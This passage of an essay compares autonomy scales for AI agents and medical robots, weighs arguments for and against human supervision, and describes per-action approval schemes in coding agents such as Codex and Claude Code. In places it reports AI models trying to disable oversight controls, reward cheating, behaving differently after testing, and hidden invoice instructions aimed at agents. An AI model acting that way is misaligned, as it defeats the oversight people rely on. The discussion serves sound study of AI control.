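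Feng and colleagues also rated products as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3, the coding agent Devin at L4 and The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, at L5. Operator's name does not match its level, because the user's role is "operator" at L1 and "collaborator" at L2.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is a reasonable default, but the level can be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of one agent that can earn money by itself and another that can do so once its user clicks to approve. The two agents are about equally risky despite being at different levels.

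### Can a weak agent run at the top level?

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its capability. This clearly holds when a developer restricts a capable agent, but it is less clear whether a developer can safely give a weak agent full autonomy.

L5 autonomy is sometimes justified. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent will do little damage unattended, as long as someone checks its results before they are used for something like paying salaries. They say L5 may also be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. They also suggest it for material so complex that a user would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. This last argument does not apply to a weak agent, which would make errors of its own.

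Outside such cases, they think the risks of L5 may usually outweigh the benefits, because small errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. It will finish a five-step job without a mistake about 77% of the time, but a 50-step job only about 8% of the time. A weak agent might therefore do well alone on a short task but fail on a long one whose steps are just as easy.

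In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are reliably aligned with what people want, and those capabilities are significantly limited. By this standard, a limited program in a sealed test environment is a better candidate for full autonomy than a highly capable one with internet access.

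L4 may suit a weak agent less well than L5 in a sealed environment, because an L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues admit that this may be hard. A weak agent that doesn't see why deleting a folder matters may delete it without asking. The user can rely less on the agent's judgement by specifying in advance which actions need approval, but then the user has to foresee the danger.

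The way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy conflicts with the claim that autonomy is independent of capability. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen accuracy on all the main tasks, it counts as L5. Otherwise the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. A weak agent left running alone in a simulation is at L5 according to the table of roles, but it would fail the test for L5.

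It seems better to distinguish the autonomy a developer has given an agent from the most autonomy at which the agent still does the job well enough. Developers are free to choose how much autonomy to give, as Feng and colleagues say, but giving an agent more than it can handle is safe only if its failures are harmless.

### Tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent

An older scale describes the AI's role instead of the user's. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set out to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They gave separate levels to performance, generality and autonomy. The autonomy levels are:

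- Level 0, no AI: a person does everything.
- Level 1, tool: the person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it.
- Level 2, consultant: the AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it.
- Level 3, collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals.
- Level 4, expert: the AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task.
- Level 5, agent: the AI is fully autonomous.

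Readers can easily confuse this scale with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which also has six levels of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent reproduce both scales without Level 0 and credit the tool-to-agent roles to Morris and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published later and adapted their levels from the driving scale. They discuss Morris and colleagues mainly for their account of generality.

The scales use the same terms differently, which causes worse confusion. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is an AI that waits to be asked, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it is a person whom the AI asks for advice while doing most of the work. A hospital that ordered a "consultant-level" agent could therefore receive either a program that only responds to requests or one that runs the project. "Collaborator" is less ambiguous because it describes both the person and the AI, but it is Level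 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale and L2 on Feng and colleagues'. Most products sold as agents also fall short of Morris and colleagues' "agent", which has full autonomy.

Feng and colleagues suggest that earlier scales tie higher levels of autonomy to greater capability. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris and colleagues hold the more moderate view that greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but the right choice among them still depends on context, including safety. A very capable AI could therefore still be used as a tool. The remaining disagreement is about how much autonomy a less capable system can have, and on this point the simulation and the calculator support Feng and colleagues' view.

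*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by both how little the user contributes and how little of the agent's behaviour the developer has written as code. These often change together, but a developer might let the AI model choose every step and still make it wait for the user's approval each time.

### Profiles instead of a single level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid some of these problems by rating four properties, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

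| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profile distinguishes between systems that a regulator would treat alike based on their autonomy rating alone. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, whereas Claude can operate a web browser and send instructions to other software.

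The efficacy rating is less convincing for software agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which people must turn the AI's output into real effects. None of these categories fits well for a financial system they mention, which can execute trades worth millions itself, because it needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. They place Claude mainly in the mediated category but note that it can also act more directly, and they describe the ratings as initial guidance that needs refinement.

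Cihon and colleagues tried to score an agent's autonomy without running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during the test. They read the code that connects the AI model to its tools and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and whether it runs in a sealed-off part of the computer. Three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the order of the agents' work, how often the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

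Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the highest rating for actions, usually because they could run code. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, which means the agents never consult the user. None received the highest rating for visibility, because all ten kept at least some record of their activity. The applications were a small selection of popular or distinctive projects, so these proportions may not hold for agents in general.

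The researchers agreed fairly well overall (0.64 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but their agreement on which actions an agent could take was only 0.30. This is a serious weakness, because that attribute is the most informative about what an unsupervised agent could do. Developers can add their own tools, which makes the range of possible actions hard to determine from the code.

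The setting for human involvement can give a misleading picture of an agent's autonomy. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent ask a person after every step, and Cihon and colleagues rate it as the lowest autonomy. However, if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. This is close to Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer waits for a limited time and then acts. Cihon and colleagues also gave opposite ratings for human involvement to two of the ten applications they assessed, Dream Team and GraphRAG, although each has one sub-agent that consults a person while the others run without one.

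Feng and colleagues object that code cannot show how the user and the agent behave together. Cihon and colleagues concede much of this. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it only after trying several ways of finding information. They answer that it may depend on the kind of action that needs approval.

### A three-level scale for medical agents

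*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for agents that work with medical images and records. The scale draws on the levels for driving and for surgical robots, and on recent scales for AI agents, but has only three steps.

At Level 1, assisted autonomy, the agent answers questions, suggests findings or fills in part of a report, and a clinician must confirm every decision. At Level 2, cooperative autonomy, it breaks a task into parts, runs specialised programs and combines the results for a clinician to review before anyone acts on them. At Level 3, fully autonomous operation, it handles the whole process, from checking scan quality to diagnosis, report and follow-up appointments. Zhu, Tian and colleagues say no current system fully achieves Level 3.

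Their Level 3 agent still calls a person when something exceptional happens, so despite its name, the level is closer to Feng and colleagues' L4 than to L5. It is also far from Level 2, where a clinician reviews the results before any clinical action. Live monitoring and later audit have no obvious place on the scale. For example, a hospital's agent might send out routine reports while a radiologist watches the queue and stops doubtful ones, or a radiologist might check a tenth of the reports the next day. The surgical scale does have a level for a person who watches and intervenes, so the scale borrowed from it lost some detail about supervision.

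### Where the scales agree

The scales agree most at the extremes. The table applies their published definitions to three versions of the economic-report agent, corresponding to Feng and colleagues' L1, L4 and L5. For the medical scale, the example is an agent that writes radiology reports under the same three arrangements. The table shows two levels where the definitions are ambiguous.

The helper is at or near the bottom of every scale. The version that stops only for approvals and missing information is at level 4 on two scales and level 3 on three others, all of which go up to 5. It is also at level 3 on the medical scale, where that level means "fully autonomous". The version with only an off switch is near the top of almost every scale, though the medical scale has no level for an agent that never calls a person.

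| Scale | Helps on request, acts only with approval | Works alone, stops for approvals and missing information | Works alone, with only an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L4 | L5 |
| Morris and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Mirsky | L1 | L3 | L4 or L5 |
| Zhu, Wang and colleagues, data agents | L1 or L2 | L3 | L3 or L4 |
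| Zhu, Tian and colleagues, medical agents | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No matching level |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement only | Lower | Middle | Higher |

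## The case for keeping a supervisor and the case for removing one

Some researchers think nobody should build fully autonomous AI, while others have built medical robots meant to work without an operator because skilled operators are scarce. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they mean different things by full autonomy.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, uses "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), uses it for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A robot that drills a planned hole in a jaw meets neither definition, even if nobody has to watch it. One could therefore accept both papers' conclusions and still let that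 robot operate unsupervised, although some of the papers' reasons would also apply to it.

### Risk grows with the control people give up

The central premise of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* is that risks to people increase as users cede control. Mitchell and her co-authors collected claims about agents from companies, industry surveys, news reports and research. They grouped these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how increasing autonomy affects each one.

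On accuracy, they argue that a simple agent's error may lead it to choose the wrong tool, while an agent that takes many steps can build on its own mistake. On security, a developer who controls which code an agent can use can also block it from contacting outsiders, but that protection weakens once the agent writes new code. Individually harmless actions may also do harm in combination, so a list of permitted actions might not be enough.

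Benefits can also grow with autonomy. The paper acknowledges this for several values, including efficiency and assistance to users, yet concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. It would be easier to defend the claim that semi-autonomous agents provide most of the benefit at less risk. But the paper lists possible harms without estimating how often they would occur, so it cannot establish whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Some of the dangers also come more from what an agent is allowed to do than from its autonomy. For example, an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, but a spending limit might prevent this as effectively as a supervisor would.

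The paper illustrates what people contribute with a nuclear false alarm, which it dates to 1980 in the text and 1979 in a footnote. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

When the possible harm is this great, one correct intervention could justify an enormous number of unnecessary checks. But the people who caught the error had a second source of information and time to consult it, while a supervisor who sees only the faulty machine's display has neither. One averted disaster also doesn't show how often people miss such errors or raise false alarms themselves.

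### Systems that pursue the wrong goal

Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments, seven of which concern what they call misaligned values (roughly, an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend). One source of the problem is training that rewards a measurable score, because the system may learn to cheat if cheating raises the score. They also cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which AI models, when strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls that let people oversee them.

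A system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards would pass its tests, which is a serious challenge to anyone who would remove the supervisor once a system has passed. Adewumi and colleagues also reject the idea that their position should eventually lapse, because they think several of their arguments will hold however good the technology becomes.

Some of the evidence Adewumi and colleagues present also counts against keeping a supervisor. They warn that a model's written account of its reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer, and that users often accept AI output without checking it. A supervisor who trusts the model and is given a misleading explanation may not offer much protection. They leave developers to work out the right kind of oversight for each use, so they do not explain how oversight would overcome these problems.

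They respond similarly to people who would rely on companies' safety measures, such as testing by outside experts and training models to refuse harmful requests. They welcome them but point out that the measures do not guarantee safety. Human oversight doesn't guarantee it either, so it is more useful to compare how much risk each removes.

Their statistical evidence is weaker. They cite an OECD count of AI incidents reported by the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed above 600 from February 2023. The rise came soon after ChatGPT's release, when many more people began using AI and many more journalists began writing about it. The count also doesn't distinguish supervised systems from unsupervised ones.

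### High automation together with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to scales like Sheridan and Verplank's because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct the focus by touching the person's face on the screen and leave the rest automated.

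Shneiderman's example of pain relief after surgery is more relevant to medical robots. A pump could choose doses from the time of day and readings from body sensors, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Another design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a combination, in which the patient asks for relief, the machine calculates a suitable dose within safe limits, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps. The patient supplies information that the machine lacks, so the patient's input would remain useful even if the machine never miscalculated a dose.

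However, much of what Shneiderman calls control is not supervision. Someone who takes a lift chooses the floor and can see where the lift is, but doesn't approve or monitor the machinery's movements. Automatic lifts replaced human operators. His examples show convincingly that people can keep control of the goal while a machine does the work, but not that someone should watch the machine do it.

Shneiderman also accepts that computers must act alone when a person has no time to intervene, as with airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. He says such designs need extensive testing and monitoring in use, and that proven ones can operate with less human supervision. His view of well-understood tasks is therefore close to that of people who would remove the supervisor. He differs from them mainly in wanting human control to stay high on complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary.

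### Robots that help the surgeon

Some surgical researchers would rather improve the surgeon's tools than replace the surgeon. In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) argue that a surgical robot should be judged above all by how it handles the unexpected, and that AI was not yet sophisticated enough to do this well. They propose a robot that learns about the surgeon as well as the patient. Sensors might track the surgeon's hand movements, gaze, muscle activity and heart rate. A computer would compare the surgeon's performance with a model of expert surgery, then almost immediately guide the surgeon's hands or adjust the robot's help. The researchers think this could work better than automation alone.

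Battaglia and colleagues themselves suggest that a surgical robot with a human operator is arguably harder to build than a fully autonomous one, because the operator is the most unpredictable part of the system. Their robot would also need a mathematical model of good surgery, and the researchers they reviewed had no agreed standard of surgical expertise from which to build one.

Their expectation was also untested. They searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patients' outcomes. Even a successful trial of their robot would be evidence for assistance rather than supervision, because the surgeon would still be operating.

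### Who answers for the harm

Even if supervisors caught no errors, there could still be reasons to keep them, and accountability is the one that writers on surgery raise most directly. Battaglia and colleagues ask whether the surgeon, the hospital, the engineer or even the robot would be legally responsible when an autonomous robot injures a patient. Avgousti, Christoforou and colleagues (2016), in *Medical telerobotic systems*, write that a fully autonomous medical robot eliminates both the physician's expertise and the physician's responsibility.

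The law could, however, hold the manufacturer or the hospital liable without requiring anyone to watch the robot. This might be fairer than blaming a supervisor who had no real chance of preventing the injury. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of AI agents are put in this position. Companies tell users to check the agent's work, but the tools for doing this properly barely exist.

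Accountability requires a reliable record of what the machine did and someone who has to answer for it. Shneiderman recommends detailed logs, reviews of near misses, and independent oversight by bodies such as regulators and insurers. All of these could happen after the event, so accountability alone is a stronger argument for auditing the machine later than for supervising it while it operates.

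### What patients agree to

Consent would matter even if supervisors caught no errors, since a patient may refuse a robot that is better than the surgeon. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviewers described current robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, then asked the patients what they would accept.

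Overall, 56% of patients were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous robotic surgery. 43% were that willing to let the robot control the instruments (the abstract gives 46%), but only 14% would let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. Every patient expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work.

Almost all the patients (98%) also said they would need to know beforehand how the robot would be used, and 86% wanted to know about the team's experience with robotic surgery. Some compared the robot's involvement to a trainee surgeon's, which they would also expect the hospital to disclose.

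Fifty volunteers from one hospital cannot show what patients in general want, and the percentages could easily change in a larger sample. The interviewers also told them about possible benefits, such as greater precision, before asking for their views. It is still striking that they all wanted a surgeon in the room, because most of them accepted the technology.

It is less clear whether patients would still want a supervisor if supervisors were proven not to help. Wu and colleagues report that patients wanted a surgeon there partly because they thought the robot added risk and the surgeon could step in, and evidence could change those beliefs. Other reasons had little to do with errors. One woman said her surgeon's warmth had made her feel safe before the operation, which a machine could not do.

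The patient's right to decide doesn't depend on any of these beliefs. It requires the hospital to say whether anyone will supervise the robot and to offer any available alternative. A well-informed patient could then choose an unsupervised robot, so consent protects the patient's choice to have a supervisor without requiring one for everybody.

### The power to stop the machine

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ends by stressing people's ability to say "no" when a system departs from human goals. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when people lack that ability. Shneiderman recounts that the plane's automatic control system relied on a single sensor and that its designers believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots received no training in switching to manual override.

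For weapons, Adewumi and colleagues endorse a proposal that people must retain the power to suspend an attack. They also cite an open letter, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers, that opposes weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Even a fully autonomous agent may have an off switch, and few people who favour unsupervised machines would object to one. The disagreement is about whether someone must watch the machine, ready to switch it off. An unattended switch is of little use when harm happens quickly, because nobody will know to press it. But a supervisor must recognise the danger in time, so the argument also depends on how well people watch.

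### People watch reliable machines badly

Advocates of unsupervised machines usually argue for one task at a time, such as reading a scan, making a trade or driving across town. Their most general premise is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and some of the best statements of this premise come from researchers who want to keep the supervisor.

Mitchell and Ghosh, who helped write the 2025 paper against full autonomy, argued together with Passi in 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". As a machine takes over more of the work, people practise less and follow events less closely, but they are still expected to step in at the hardest moments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. AI agents also produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. Users who get repeated permission requests stop paying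 attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies should redesign oversight rather than abandon it. Developers could make the agent pause at important points and build displays that help a user catch up. Employers could rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. Critics can reply that these measures take time and money, and that autonomous systems should be compared with supervision as companies will actually provide it. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether the measures restore enough attention.

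The same premise leads to different conclusions about driving at SAE Level 2, which relies on the driver to keep watching the road. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, American investigators criticised introducing automation "because we can" without enough thought for the person using it. Shneiderman adds that the name "Autopilot" suggests more than the system can do, and that the design let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention.

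If drivers stop watching once a car steers well, a developer can try harder to keep them attentive, or can skip Levels 2 and 3 and wait until the car needs no driver. Shneiderman prefers gradual additions such as lane keeping and automatic braking, followed by supervision from regional centres that each oversee thousands of cars. In 2020 he thought it might be too much to expect that passengers could read or sleep while the car drove within a decade. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in limited areas of some cities, which shows that developers can skip the middle levels, but doesn't show whether a good supervisor would have made those cars safer.

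### People interfere and slow things down

A supervisor can also spoil correct work, and below the break-even error rate this does more harm than the supervision prevents. Shneiderman advocates human control but warns against too much of it. Engineers sometimes trust a simple automatic rule more than a trained person. Pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground, and some trains prevent their drivers from taking curves too fast.

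Such rules work because the forbidden action is nearly always wrong and a sensor can recognise the situation. They are poor evidence about cases like a surgeon stopping a robot because something looks odd. They also don't show that supervisors often make things worse, since a pilot who makes mistakes at the controls might still be good at noticing a machine's mistakes.

A more straightforward argument for removing a supervisor is that people are too slow. Control systems for surgical robots typically make between 100 and 1,000 adjustments a second, according to Battaglia and colleagues, so no one could approve each of them. The same problem now affects software agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), time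 pressure can also make reviews worse, so more requests for approval can mean less protection.

Both sides cite high-speed trading. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues against letting programs trade this autonomously, because they could destabilise a market before anyone can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Someone who values the speed could answer that a person who cannot react in time is no safeguard, and that automatic limits on losses would do more good. Shneiderman notes that sudden crashes caused by these programs have cost billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate records. Surgeons often cannot repair the damage from an error, so the argument from speed is weaker where harm is permanent and the machine could safely wait.

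Adewumi and colleagues answer the claim that people are a bottleneck and that society would advance faster without them in the loop by arguing that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of worth. They would keep human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. This is a reason to preserve meaningful work, but supervision may not provide it. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who find reviewing an agent's output stultifying and describe it as babysitting.

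### When there is no supervisor to be had

The case for autonomous ultrasound begins with a shortage of skilled operators. A good scan depends on the operator, who has to find the right place on the body, press with the right force and keep adjusting the probe. Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, write that training is long and expensive, and that skilled operators are lacking in poor and remote regions, disaster zones and space missions. Even where there are enough operators, the work causes lasting muscle and joint injuries, and different doctors can reach different diagnoses for the same patient.

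*A fully autonomous robotic ultrasound system for thyroid scanning* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that finds the thyroid gland in a patient's neck, scans it from several directions and rates any lumps for signs of cancer. The robot presses the probe against the neck with a force of 2 to 4 newtons and stops if the patient moves too much. Su and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean that the robot scanned without help, but an operator still supervised it using a camera view of the procedure. The study therefore shows that a robot may not need help with scanning, but it doesn't show that the supervisor was unnecessary.

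Where supervisors are scarce, the alternative to an unsupervised robot may be no scan at all. Suppose 100 people in a district have a disease that a supervised robot would detect in 90% of cases and an unsupervised one in 70%. If there are only enough supervisors for half the patients, a rule that requires supervision finds 45 cases, while unsupervised robots find 70. Supervision improves detection among the patients who get it, but requiring it leaves more people undiagnosed. Using supervisors where they are available and letting the robot work alone elsewhere would find 80 cases. The example leaves out false alarms, which could send healthy people for needless biopsies and would reduce the advantage of unsupervised scans.

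An expert could also operate the robot from a distance. In 2001 a surgeon in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Avgousti and colleagues favour remote operation because it brings the specialist's judgement to the patient, but they say delays and lost data are serious obstacles. The 2001 operation used a dedicated fibre-optic link across the Atlantic, which they do not consider realistic for ordinary use. Remote operation saves the expert's travel but not the time each scan takes, so it helps more when experts are far from patients than when there are too few experts.

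The argument from scarcity is also incomplete. Qin and colleagues distinguish a robot that can move the probe safely from one that can make diagnostic decisions, such as whether the images are good enough and whether a scan has failed. A clinic without a doctor gains little from steady scans that no one there can interpret. The clinic might send the scans to a hospital, where a doctor could read them later without watching the robot. This would remove the live supervisor, but the clinic would still depend on scarce medical judgement.

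### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if both sides knew how many errors supervisors correct and how many they introduce. People who want supervisors tend to assume that they correct more errors than they introduce, while opponents point to inattention and needless interference. The balance may differ between a surgeon watching one drill and a programmer approving a hundred commands, so each kind of work needs its own error counts.

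Rare, severe failures are harder to study. If a robot fails dangerously once in 10,000 operations, a trial of 1,000 operations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 30,000 operations, and one failure would still be too little evidence to estimate how often supervisors catch them. Advocates of supervision can therefore argue that removing the supervisor may be unsafe even after a trial with no failures. Their opponents can answer that a person who has watched thousands of operations without a failure may be the least likely to notice one.

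They also disagree about how far success on a narrow task supports full autonomy on a broader one. Lifts became safe to leave unattended partly because lift shafts are much alike. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can test an AI agent as thoroughly as a lift, because developers design agents for situations that no one has listed in advance. If they are right, a good record at drilling or scanning could justify removing the supervisor from that task, but we could infer very little from it about an agent asked to run an office.

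## The case for setting supervision action by action

An agent that runs an office might read thousands of documents, send dozens of emails and make a few payments in a week. A person who had to approve every step would spend most of her time on harmless ones, but without any approval the agent could send the company's savings to a fraudster. A third position in the dispute is therefore that supervision should depend on how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could undo it, rather than being set at one level for the whole system.

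The consultancy Gartner gives companies similar advice. According to IT-Online, Gartner thinks many companies either lock their agents down or trust them completely. Locking down a simple agent slows the work and tempts staff to build unofficial tools, while trusting a more autonomous one exposes the company to errors and attacks.

### Consequence and reversibility

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email it sent to a customer.

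Knowing whether an action can be reversed is of little use without knowing its consequences. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, but sending one is unlikely to do much harm. A wrong price on a website takes seconds to correct, but customers may have placed hundreds of orders by then. It seems most useful to ask how much harm would remain after someone noticed the mistake and repaired what they could.

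The break-even condition shows why this should affect supervision. The supervisor in this example catches 60% of an agent's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct actions. If a wrong payment does 100 times the harm of a wrong override, she reduces harm as long as the agent gets more than about one payment in 3,000 wrong. If a mistake in a draft does less harm than a wrong override, because the reader can easily fix it, the break-even error rate is far higher. She could therefore reduce harm by supervising the agent's payments but increase it by supervising its drafts.

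### Sorting the actions of an invoice agent

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its invoices. The company could sort the agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, then choose when a person supervises each one.

| Action | Example | If it goes wrong | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens invoices in a mailbox | Little direct harm, but a fraudster may have hidden instructions in an invoice | Later audit, with access to that mailbox only |
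| Write | Enters an invoice in the accounts | Someone can correct the entry | Later audit of a sample |
| Send | Emails 300 payment reminders | Nobody can recall them | Live monitoring, with the emails going out gradually so that a person can stop them |
| Spend | Pays a supplier | The bank may not recover the money | Prior approval above £200 or for a new account |
| Delete | Removes old records | Only a backup could restore them | Prior approval |

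The company can also change the action itself. If the agent moves old records to an archive instead of deleting them, mistakes become reversible and a later audit may be enough.

The next step is to name a supervisor for each action, a substitute, and someone who can reverse mistakes. If nobody can reach the supervisor, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. This default matches Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not Level 6.

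The company also needs a rule for when to change the level of supervision. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, advises deciding in advance what success rate, over how many cases, would justify less supervision. Once the agent has met that standard, reviewers should regularly ask why it doesn't yet have more autonomy. These reviews only encourage more autonomy, so the company should also decide what would bring back prior approval, such as two wrong payments in six months. It could also let each permission expire unless the person responsible renews it.

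IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, chose how closely to supervise an AI agent on its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. It proposes a solution, the employee who asked confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

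Some of these ratings are debatable. Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access does not retrieve the files they have already copied, so an audit two weeks later could come too late.

### Permission settings in coding agents

*Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sandbox, or closed-off part of the computer, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Under the "on-request" policy, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside, while under "never" it does not ask. An agent with the "never" policy and a strict sandbox has a lot of autonomy but little authority.

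An agent's internet access can be set site by site. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits the agents its own staff use. These agents can reach expected sites, cannot reach certain others, and need approval for unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scheme that takes reversibility into account more directly. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can use read-only tools and edit files inside the project folder without a check. The edits are exempt because programmers can review them in the project's record of changes. Most other actions, including web requests and changes outside the folder, go through a check first.

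Approvals also differ in how long they last. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent. A permanent approval covers future actions the user has not seen. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a previously allowed command appears in a suspicious form.

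Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, are harder to supervise this way. A click that opens a page looks much like a click that confirms a payment. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex manual, explains that requests to use an app still go directly to the user. But permission for an app is imprecise, since an email program can both read messages and send them.

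Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission requests. An earlier account from Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Users' settings are better evidence that the requests annoy them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

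*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Since a Python program can read, send or delete almost anything, that one rule makes sorting actions largely pointless.

### A second model as approver

Both companies now let users have an AI model do most of the approving. When Codex needs to leave its sandbox in Auto-review mode, a separate agent considers the user's request and the harm the action could do, then approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of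 the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. OpenAI also stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Anthropic made a similar system the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. The model that checks each action receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system withholds the agent's explanations and the web pages and files the agent has read, so these can't lead the model to a bad decision.

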